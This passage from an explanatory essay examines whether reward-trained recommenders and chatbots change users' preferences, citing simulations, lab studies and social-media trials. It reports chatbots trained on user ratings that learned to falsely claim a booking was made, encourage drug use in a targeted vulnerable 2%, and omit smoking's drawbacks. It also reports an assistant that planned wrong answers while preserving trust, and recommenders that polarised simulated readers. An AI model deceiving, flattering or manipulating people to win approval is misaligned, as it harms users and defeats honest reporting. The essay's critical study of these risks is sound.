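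That evidence is out of date. The strongest models of late 2026 solve research problems in mathematics, which takes long chains of unfamiliar steps. The argument about design could still hold, because a system may do something reliably without its design guaranteeing it, but then the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the system has merely memorised its answers. Eponon and colleagues' own classification also complicates the charge of behaviourism. They trace only the reward stage to behaviourism, and trace deep learning, which all these models use, to the cognitive psychology that replaced it.

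Dennett's essay suggests a better way to decide whether a history of reward is enough to explain what a chatbot does. Dennett imagines two chess programs that play each other all night, adjusting themselves after every game, with no record of the games. The next morning, a person who knows chess can still predict many of their moves by looking for good ones. Skinner, with no history to consult, could make the same predictions and then say that something must have reinforced similar moves overnight, but his only grounds would be that his theory requires it.

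People who use chatbots are in much the same position, since they don't know which answers earned rewards in training but can often predict a reply from the meaning of the question. A user might ask what to do in a hold-up, then add that the gun is plastic, that the robber is a confused child or that the wallet contains someone's only supply of medicine. A chatbot that repeats "hand over your wallet" every time is behaving like the wasp, but if its advice changes sensibly with each new detail, a list of previously rewarded answers explains it badly.

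## When a system changes what a person wants

A preference shift occurs when a system's actions change what a person wants. Ratings of a chatbot's answers depend on the raters' standards, so training on those ratings can raise them by improving the answers, but it could also raise them by changing the standards. Similarly, software that learns from clicks or visits could get more of them by changing what its users want.

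### Why changing the user can pay

Suppose a woman wants chess videos on half her evenings and cooking videos on the other half. An app shows her one video each evening but can't detect which kind she wants, so she watches half of what it shows. If she came to want cooking on nine evenings in ten, the app could show only cooking and she would watch 90%. She would watch more because she had become easier to predict, not because the videos were better or the app had more information about her moods.

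The app might cause this change by showing her only cooking videos for a few months. It would lose no clicks by doing so, because a cooking video suits her as often as a chess video does, so even software that never plans ahead could drift into it. Other changes reduce clicks at first and increase them only later, so the software benefits from them only if it plans far enough ahead. People can also become easier to satisfy. An app with thousands of car videos and few gardening videos will do better with users who like cars.

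Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) summarises his point, which is that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. The software can do this without any concept of persuasion. In RL, the effect of a video on the woman is part of the transition function, so software that learns which actions lead to more reward later may learn to change her, just as LinkedIn's software can learn to wait before sending a message.

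In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike described a broader version of the problem, which they call auto-induced distributional shift: a learning system changes the mix of people or data it has to deal with. Kasirzadeh and Evans write in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023) that a recommender can do this by attracting more users who are easy to serve, or by changing the users it already has. An app that drove away everyone who liked chess would show the same rise in average viewing as one that made them stop liking it. Researchers have to follow individual users to tell the two apart.

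Krueger's team studied population-based training, in which several versions of a model run side by side and the more successful ones replace the others. They used simple neural networks, not the deep RL that large recommenders now use. Their work and Russell's argument establish that a system can have an incentive to change people. Its success depends on whether people change in the profitable direction and whether the system learns this during training.

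The argument doesn't depend on the narrow learning claim, because a person's wants can change through news or argument as well as through reward. But it does depend on a stronger control claim than the one needed for a notification system, because the software must predictably affect what people will want later, not only whether they open the app today.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The standard mathematical description of an RL problem, called a Markov decision process, has one reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions, written

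R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function now gives the probability of the next cognitive state as well as the next external state, so the software's action can change the standard the person uses to judge its later actions. Researchers can also use the notation to ask how a person in one cognitive state would judge something that happens to them in another.

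In their main example, software can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original views.

| Bob's standard | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Altered | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the software acts three times. Influencing Bob scores −100 the first time, because he still has his original standard, and 100 each of the next two times by his altered standard, for a total of 100. Doing nothing three times scores 30, which is 70 less. Over only two steps, doing nothing would score higher, with 20 against 0 for influence.

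The result depends on which Bob does the judging:

| Standard | Influence three times | Do nothing three times |
|---|---|---|
| Original throughout | −300 | 30 |
| Altered throughout | 300 | −300 |
| Whichever Bob has at each step | 100 | 30 |

The last row uses what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. They argue that RL recommenders implicitly maximise it, because a click reflects what someone wants at that moment. A recommender trained this way will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

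To argue from these numbers that Bob gains more than he loses, a defender of real-time reward must assume that a point for the original Bob is worth the same as a point for the altered Bob. It is hard to see how anyone could check this. The two Bobs can't settle the matter by stating how strongly they feel, because if the original Bob could raise his objection to −1,000 to protect himself, the altered Bob could raise his enthusiasm in return.

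Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this problem, since the software would then leave him alone. But suppose the developers first measure his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. The software will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will try to revive it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The same could happen to a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values change between generations and when conditions change abruptly, so systems that hold users to their past preferences will fit them worse over time.

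A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, but hates it once he becomes one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, because this counts as success by his original standard, even though he now rates every step at −10.

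### Eight ways to choose a standard

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users can change.

| Objective | Standard it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person has at each step | Can reward changing people |
| Final reward | The one the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The one the person starts with | Can lock people in or make them miserable |
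| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Can still push people, as with Derek |
| Constrained real-time | The current one, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | May allow almost no action |
| Myopic | The current one, for the next response only | Can still favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One that the designers consider correct | Designers have to know which is correct |
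| Unambiguous desirability | All of them must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | May allow no action at all |

Final reward has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight. But in Bob's case it justifies influencing him even if the software acts only once, since he will approve afterwards. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF similar to this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds.

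Having a system plan fewer steps ahead protects users only in some cases. It protects Bob because changing what he wants increases the system's reward only over three steps or more. But clickbait gets a click at once and makes users trust the feed less later, so a system has to plan further ahead to account for the lost trust.

Carroll and colleagues judge that, unless the designers choose the right standard in advance, only the constrained objective and unambiguous desirability produce acceptable behaviour with both Bob and Derek. Under these two objectives, the system does nothing in either case. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious, and that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change. Designers then have to accept a system that does less or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

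These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it fails often. The researchers are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends and children whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it.

### Polarising simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied whether an RL program would discover this kind of influence on its own. They call it user tampering when a recommender changes users' opinions as part of a strategy to increase long-term engagement.

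Kasirzadeh and Evans start from the fact that users with identical records can have different interests. Those interests affect what users click next, and the articles users see may change their interests. A recommendation can therefore raise later rewards by changing the user. To decide whether a program exploits this, Kasirzadeh and Evans would compare the policy it learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies differ, the program is tampering.

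In their simulation, a program made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. It trained on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The researchers built in a backfire effect, based on studies of social media. When users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

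A rough calculation shows what the program could gain by changing the user. If it showed the strong left user only left-wing articles and the user never changed, it would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's chance of clicking to the limit, it would get 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

The program learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. By the second half, the users had moved further left, and the program showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on the centrist, because opposing articles had no effect on that user. The strategy also appeared with four kinds of user that were not in the training data.

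A much cruder program earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their program repeatedly learned the polarising strategy when a safer one would have done about as well. The cruder program's result also suggests that a company could avoid deliberate polarisation with little loss of reward, at least in a setting like this one.

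The simulated users were five sets of probabilities, and the researchers built in the backfire effect that the program exploited. The simulation is good evidence that RL can find such a weakness if it exists, but it provides no evidence that real readers have the weakness, or that an RL system running a real feed could find it among millions of articles and many other influences.

### Measuring and penalising shifts

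Two years before their work on Bob, some of the same researchers proposed a way to catch harmful shifts before a company releases a recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues train a user model on old records of what people saw and chose, then run the new recommender on this model to predict how people's preferences would develop.

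The researchers judge the predictions against "safe shifts", changes that designers trust not to cause much harm. One crude version is no change at all, and the other is the "natural" change that would occur if users saw random recommendations. For each item a user picks under the new recommender, the researchers estimate how much the user would have valued it with those safer preferences. If users enjoy items that they would otherwise have disliked, the recommender has probably changed their preferences. During training, the recommender can then earn reward for items that do well by current, initial and natural preferences combined.

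The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users began near 130 degrees and tended to adopt whatever preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy. In some parts of the circle they chose more predictably, which gave the recommender more reward. An RL recommender without a penalty moved nearly all users' preferences to one spot. A myopic recommender, which optimized only for the next choice, shifted them in the same direction but less strongly.

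| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Myopic | RL | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary RL system scored highest on current engagement, but its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty corrected this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that few companies would accept willingly.

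Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used their learned user model instead, it correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it badly underestimated the damage, giving the unpenalised system a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. The method also assumes a known rule connecting preferences with choices, and every attempt to infer wants from behaviour needs an assumption of this kind. The researchers chose a setting in which RL would manipulate users, and they say real users' preferences will probably change in more complicated ways.

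### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Language models can influence people far more subtly than a choice between three news sources can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models, in conversations of one or two exchanges. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly updated it to favour replies that got a thumbs-up.

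In one setting, users talked about a problem such as a temptation to take drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training. In another, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even their most extreme views. In the last setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. Those who did gave better ratings later in the conversation.

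Few people would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the first experiment with a population in which only 2% of users did. Each user came with a short background, which implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

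Such a small group matters when a chatbot can single it out. Suppose harmful encouragement gains one point with each of two vulnerable users and loses one with each of the other 98. A chatbot that treats everyone alike would lose 96 points by offering it. One that can tell the users apart can offer it only to the vulnerable two and gain two points, so the majority's good judgement no longer protects the minority. Williams and colleagues found the same targeting when the backgrounds didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

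Attempts to prevent this behaviour had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but left it almost as harmful. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to nudging users away from making them, which is harder to detect. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from before.

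As in both recommender studies, no human users took part. Williams and colleagues admit that the smoking setting is unrealistic, but argue that their results matter if even a few real users reward harmful replies. That seems reasonable, but real users may be harder to identify than the study's characters, whose backgrounds were written by another language model to differ in one trait.

Most of these results also have more to do with winning users' approval than with changing what they want. A user who believes a false claim about a booking still wants the ticket, and a user whom the chatbot encourages to take drugs already wanted to take them. Only the smoking setting comes close to creating a new want. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn to get good ratings without serving people, and changing what people want would be one way to do that.

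### Which changes are legitimate?

Most people would say that the software should not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will give her energy, or leave her alone. She rates a nudge at −100 when she is tired, but at 100 when she is energised, and then she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she will be too tired to welcome it.

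Many people would side with the energised Diana and with the original Bob. But a rule based only on the rewards and how they change must treat the two cases alike, so if it nudges Diana, it will also show Bob conspiracy theories. To tell the cases apart, designers need other information. Even Diana's case is debatable, because a trainer that overrides her objections may be failing to respect her wishes.

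Education, therapy, advertising and flattery all change what people want. A student takes a course on opera and comes to love Wagner. A man treated for a fear of flying starts to want holidays abroad. An advertisement makes a teenager want expensive trainers, and a writer whose chatbot praises every draft no longer wants criticism. Most people would accept the first two changes more readily than the last two, although therapy can change a person far more than an advertisement does.

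Consent in advance explains some of the difference. The man asked for help with his fear, whereas the writer did not ask to become complacent. But children don't usually choose to go to school, and the student couldn't know beforehand what it would be like to love Wagner. Approval afterwards is no better a test, because Bob also approves once he has been altered.

A more demanding test is whether people would endorse the change if they understood how it came about. If the writer learned that the chatbot praises everything, he would probably want criticism again. The student can learn exactly how her teacher chose the recordings and still love Wagner. An advertisement that explains why a bicycle's brakes work in the rain gives the cyclist a reason she can check, but one that just shows attractive people riding the bicycle does not.

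This test seems the most promising of the three, but it needs a standard for being well informed. Some philosophers ask what a fully informed, impartial and calm observer would choose, and Roderick Firth thought this observer would have to be omniscient. Nobody can consult such an observer, so a practical version of the test would tell users how the system works and ask what they think. But Bob might learn that an algorithm showed him the conspiracy theories and feel grateful to it. To rule out his endorsement, someone has to decide that his new beliefs are false.

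### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin think designers should find out which changes people want in themselves, and so consider their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a trashy film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and be unhappy about that. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so he might welcome a recommender that gradually changed his taste. People also care about how they change. They may be glad to develop an interest by reading, but object if a company sets out to give them the same interest.

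Meta-preferences could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana wishes she were someone who enjoyed exercise, the trainer's reason to nudge her comes from Diana herself, even when she is tired. The original Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions evaluate actions, not changes from one cognitive state to another.

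Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people how an item may change their preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals could say whether this reflects a taste they want to keep. Both ideas are sensible for large or foreseeable changes, but applying them to every video would be tiresome. Most shifts probably build up over hundreds of items that are harmless on their own.

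Meta-preferences can also be influenced. A single visit to a fast-food restaurant may not affect someone's wish to be healthy, but a serious illness can. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change people's meta-preferences first and then satisfy them. The incentive Russell described would then apply to meta-preferences as well. Asking people about their meta-preferences before they start using a system would help, but would bring back the problem of lock-in if they later changed their minds for good reasons.

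When someone's answers change, developers also have to work out why. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements differ from one occasion to the next. Some may have thought harder about the question, in which case an AI system should give their later answers more weight. Others may be answering inconsistently, and the system should then treat the variation as noise. It may not be possible to tell which has happened from the answers alone.

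### The search for a neutral baseline

If nobody can agree on which changes are good, designers might at least limit how far a system moves people from where they would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues use "natural" preferences for this purpose in their 2022 study. Ideally, these would be the preferences a person would develop with access to everything and the ability to take it all in. Since nobody can observe those, the researchers approximate them using random recommendations.

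Ashton and Franklin like the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift but object to using random recommendations to define it. Random recommendations also influence users. If most of the videos on a platform are about celebrities, a random feed will be mostly about celebrities, and users may become interested in them. Removing the recommender isn't neutral either, because users will spend the time watching television or talking to friends, which also influence what they want. A follower of Skinner would add that some environment has shaped every preference a person has.

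Some influences may still be worse than others, but a baseline can't show which ones are bad. Someone with depression might naturally go months without wanting to see anyone, and a therapy chatbot that kept them close to that baseline would be useless. A baseline is still useful for measuring influence, since researchers can't say how much a feed changed people without comparing it with something. They could compare two feeds, for example, without claiming that either is natural.

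*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system moves a person's expected preferences from an explicit baseline, defined as their expected preferences under a chosen reference policy. It caps both the total difference over a period and the change in any one step. Suppose a man's interest in politics would have stayed at 3 on a scale of 10, but an app raises it by half a point a month. Over three months, the differences are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which add up to 3. If the limit for the period were 2, the app would exceed it in the third month, although each month's change was small.

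The proposal accepts that preferences change naturally, and that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. The cap would be a useful safeguard against rapid, hidden shifts. But on its own it would restrict a teacher who inspired a student as much as software that radicalised one, so designers would still have to decide when to relax it, as well as measure the shift. When they can't observe preferences directly, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing what people would do in the same fixed situation, which brings back the problem of inferring wants from behaviour.

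## How far such systems steer people in practice

The programs that learned to polarise readers or mislead users did so with simulated people. Experiments on real people are a better test of the control claim, but they measure different kinds of steering. A video app might get a woman to tap on a clip about immigration, keep her watching for another ten minutes, leave her in the habit of opening it at bedtime even after she has lost interest in the videos, or change what she thinks about immigration. Evidence that software can influence a momentary choice or the time people spend isn't evidence that it can create a lasting habit or change a belief or value.

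### Choices in the laboratory

Steering is easiest to measure in simple computer tasks, where the software controls nearly everything that happens. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used records of people doing three such tasks to train a neural network to predict their responses. They then trained RL software to influence this network's responses before testing the software on real people.

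In one task, 157 people chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. Software decided when to assign rewards to each square, but it had to assign exactly 25 to each. It was designed to make people prefer one of the squares, and they picked that square 70% of the time. Broadly, it assigned rewards to the target square when people were likely to choose it, and to the other square when people were unlikely to choose that one.

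In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The software controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no information about how each person was doing. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for those who saw a random one.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and decided how much to give the software. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the software chose how much to return. One version of the software, trained to earn as much as possible, made significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. It tended to repay generously at first and less later. Another version, trained by the same method to make the two sides' earnings equal, reduced the gap between them.

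RL caused these effects, because the trained policy chose the rewards, shapes and repayments. But the user model was just as important. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained software to steer a standard model-free learner. When they tried it on the model of human choices, it achieved a bias of only 58%, compared with 76% for software trained on that model. This fits the evidence that people don't simply learn a value for each option from its past rewards. It also means that a company with a poor theory of its users would steer them less well.

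A program without any RL did about as well on a nearly identical task. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their entry in a competition to bias people's choices, which tested 3,521 people in all. Their hand-written rules gave rewards on the target side in a regular pattern for as long as the person stayed with it. The 262 people who faced this program picked the target side 69.8% of the time, more than under any rival entry, so steering on this scale clearly doesn't require RL. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), however, concludes that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in its task.

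People can be steered even when they think about their choices. Suppose someone picks the left side 70 times and finds 18 rewards, then picks the right side 30 times and finds six. The left has given a reward 26% of the time and the right only 20%, so it makes sense to prefer the left. The person can't see that each side had 25 rewards. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that this mistake lost people rewards. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 on average, and the rest earned 24.6.

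The control claim is therefore true of momentary choices when software controls both the rewards and what people can find out about them. Outside the laboratory, people can ask a friend, compare products or close the app. They also usually care more about the outcome than about a one-cent smiley face, which might make them harder or easier to steer. None of these tasks tested whether the preference lasted after the software stopped.

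### An assistant that gives bad advice

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) later tested RL against people who could talk to one another. In the experiment, 75 university students in teams of three answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After each discussion, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and the team's score was the number of points given to correct answers. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the remaining 15, it tried to lower the team's score without losing too much trust, using a model of how trust changes to plan when to give a wrong answer.

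The researchers tried two such models. Teams scored significantly lower when the assistant used a neural network trained on earlier players. With a simpler model from psychology, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Since both assistants planned ahead, the difference suggests that an accurate user model makes this kind of attack more effective.

The experiment is weaker evidence about RL itself. Musaffar and colleagues compared each team's later rounds with its earlier ones, when the assistant was mostly honest. A fairer test of the planning would have included an assistant that gave just as many wrong answers at random, since bad advice lowers scores regardless of when it is given. The teams learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had lowered their scores. They could learn this because they saw the correct answer after every round, whereas someone who asks a chatbot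 about a pension may not discover a mistake for decades.

### Large effects on use, small effects on attitudes

Social media feeds reach far more people than laboratory tasks do, and researchers have tested them during real election campaigns. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for some Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. These users spent about 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram, but the researchers detected no change in affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one). For Facebook users, the researchers could rule out average effects larger than roughly 0.03 standard deviations.

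In two related experiments, political attitudes also stayed the same when researchers removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that agreed with them, according to the project summary in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess.

One reason for the contrast is that a feed affects use directly, whereas a political attitude also depends on family, work, television and years of earlier experience. A user who finds the next post dull can leave at once, and the log records the lost minutes. Another reason is that the chronological feed raised the share of political posts on Facebook only slightly, from about 14% to about 16%, and a user would already have agreed with some of the extra posts. It would be surprising if that had changed a user's view of the other party much in a few weeks.

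The new feed also changed several things at once. Users saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. If some of these changes increased hostility and others reduced it, their effects could have cancelled out.

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign and gave them a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

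People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. Both estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The researchers surveyed people the day after the trial, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were using the feed but not in the later survey.

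Time spent on X and the number of visits did not change significantly. This is the reverse of the 2020 result, in which use fell sharply and attitudes stayed the same. The contrast is a good reason not to treat use as a measure of attitudes, or attitudes as a measure of use. The reordering involved no RL, so the trial shows only that hostile posts can affect feelings. It is less clear whether software trained on engagement would choose such posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

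### Switching the algorithm on and off

Most trials switch off the ranked feed for people who already use one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching it off and switching it on. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Around a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the trial. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

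| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The shift appeared in answers to questions about policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. For example, 41% of users who switched to the ranked feed expressed a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The change seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

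Gauthier and colleagues think switching the ranking off did nothing because of the accounts people had followed. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. After seven weeks, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. This effect lasts without depending on habit, because a user who follows an account once, perhaps for a good reason, keeps receiving its posts.

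The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. If it is right, the 2020 trials may have underestimated the effects of ranking, because their participants had already used ranked feeds for years.

The role of RL is also unclear. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's whole ranking system with no ranking, so their result includes the effect of anything the company did to favour particular content. X's published code weights predictions of likes, replies and other engagement, which engineers can do without RL. To find out what RL adds, a platform would have to compare an RL ranker with a non-RL ranker that has the same target.

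Other ways of ranking can also reduce polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternatives on 9,386 social media users recruited before the 2024 US election. Four were meant to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news. Three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time. The study found no significant effect on the others, which included mental health and political knowledge.

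### What short trials can't show

A trial that lasts a few weeks can easily miss a change that builds up over decades. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.03 a year. If feeds caused all the recent growth at that rate, six weeks without them would prevent a rise of about 0.003, a tenth of the smallest effect the Facebook experiment could detect. The null result therefore doesn't establish that feeds have little effect over many years.

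That evidence doesn't support the critics either, and other evidence suggests that social media isn't the main cause of polarisation. Polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. The economist Levi Boxell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries have social media but no similar rise.

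Trials also miss effects that reach everyone. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, points out that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, and this gradually changes what all users can see. Suppose ranking has led people to write more angry posts, so that a chronological feed now contains 20 in every 100 instead of ten, and a ranked feed contains 22. A trial that compares the two feeds will find a difference of two, although ranking is responsible for 12. The people a platform steers most may therefore be those who post, and Lindström's experiment with memes suggests that they respond to likes. Clementson suggests that the mixed results of short trials may understate the effect of ranking because they miss this change in what people post, but measuring it would require comparing whole communities.

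Few trials test lasting habits. The best evidence comes from paying people to use their phones less. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found in *Digital Addiction* (2022) that a temporary payment for cutting down on social media reduced people's use even after it ended. This suggests that past use makes later use more likely, as the broad learning claim predicts. However, some people may have kept their use down because they discovered they liked having more free time. The experiment varied the payment and not the ranking, so it doesn't show whether RL makes the habit stronger.

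### Flattery, reliance and persuasion by chatbots

Unlike a feed of other people's posts, a chatbot can respond to the details of a person's life. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with more than 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, flattering answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated these answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

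The experiments measured beliefs and intentions straight after a conversation. People may later act differently, for example by apologising the next morning after saying they wouldn't, or by not returning to a chatbot they said they would use again. The experiments compared more and less flattering answers, not different training methods, so they don't show that RL caused the flattery. They do show that human ratings could reward it. A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings like these will push it towards flattery unless something else in the training prevents this.

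Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used automated checks to search about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for those that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed subjects such as relationships. Users tended to rate conversations with more potential for these effects favourably.

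The rate is low, but even at one in 10,000, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 such cases. The study measured the potential for harm, and transcripts rarely show what people went on to believe or do. For example, a woman who asks Claude to write a message ending her relationship may have made up her mind weeks earlier. Claude's training included RL, but the study did not compare Claude with a model trained without it.

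*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, came closer to testing the effect of reward. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in experiments with 19 language models on 707 political issues. For some models, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would persuade people. Those models then drafted several replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

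Training chatbots to persuade made them as much as 51% more persuasive, so a conversation that would have moved someone six points on a 100-point scale might move them nine. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added much less. The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims, and these claims were less accurate than those of other chatbots. In one experiment, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

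This is the strongest evidence here that optimising for a reward can change beliefs. Choosing among drafts with a reward model is not strictly RL, because the chatbot doesn't learn a new policy from the scores, but developers could use the same scores for RL. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics for a study, whereas at home many people would leave a chatbot that argued with them. The method worked by giving people what looked like good reasons, so its success supports the control claim but not the sufficiency claim.

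### The dispute over the size of the effects

In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer and activist Cory Doctorow argues that many critics of technology companies believe the companies' own sales claims. Firms tell advertisers that their data lets them change what people do, and critics such as Shoshana Zuboff believe this and condemn it. Doctorow thinks much of the apparent persuasion is just good targeting. If an app shows advertisements for prams to pregnant women, many will buy prams, but most would have bought one anyway. He thinks the companies' power comes more from monopoly than from mind control.

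The objection is strong when the evidence is a count of sales or clicks with no comparison group. It is weaker against randomised trials. Product teams at LinkedIn and Meta compared users randomly assigned to different systems, so targeting can't explain their gains in use. But those gains are mostly a few per cent, and they are little evidence of whether a company can change what people believe.

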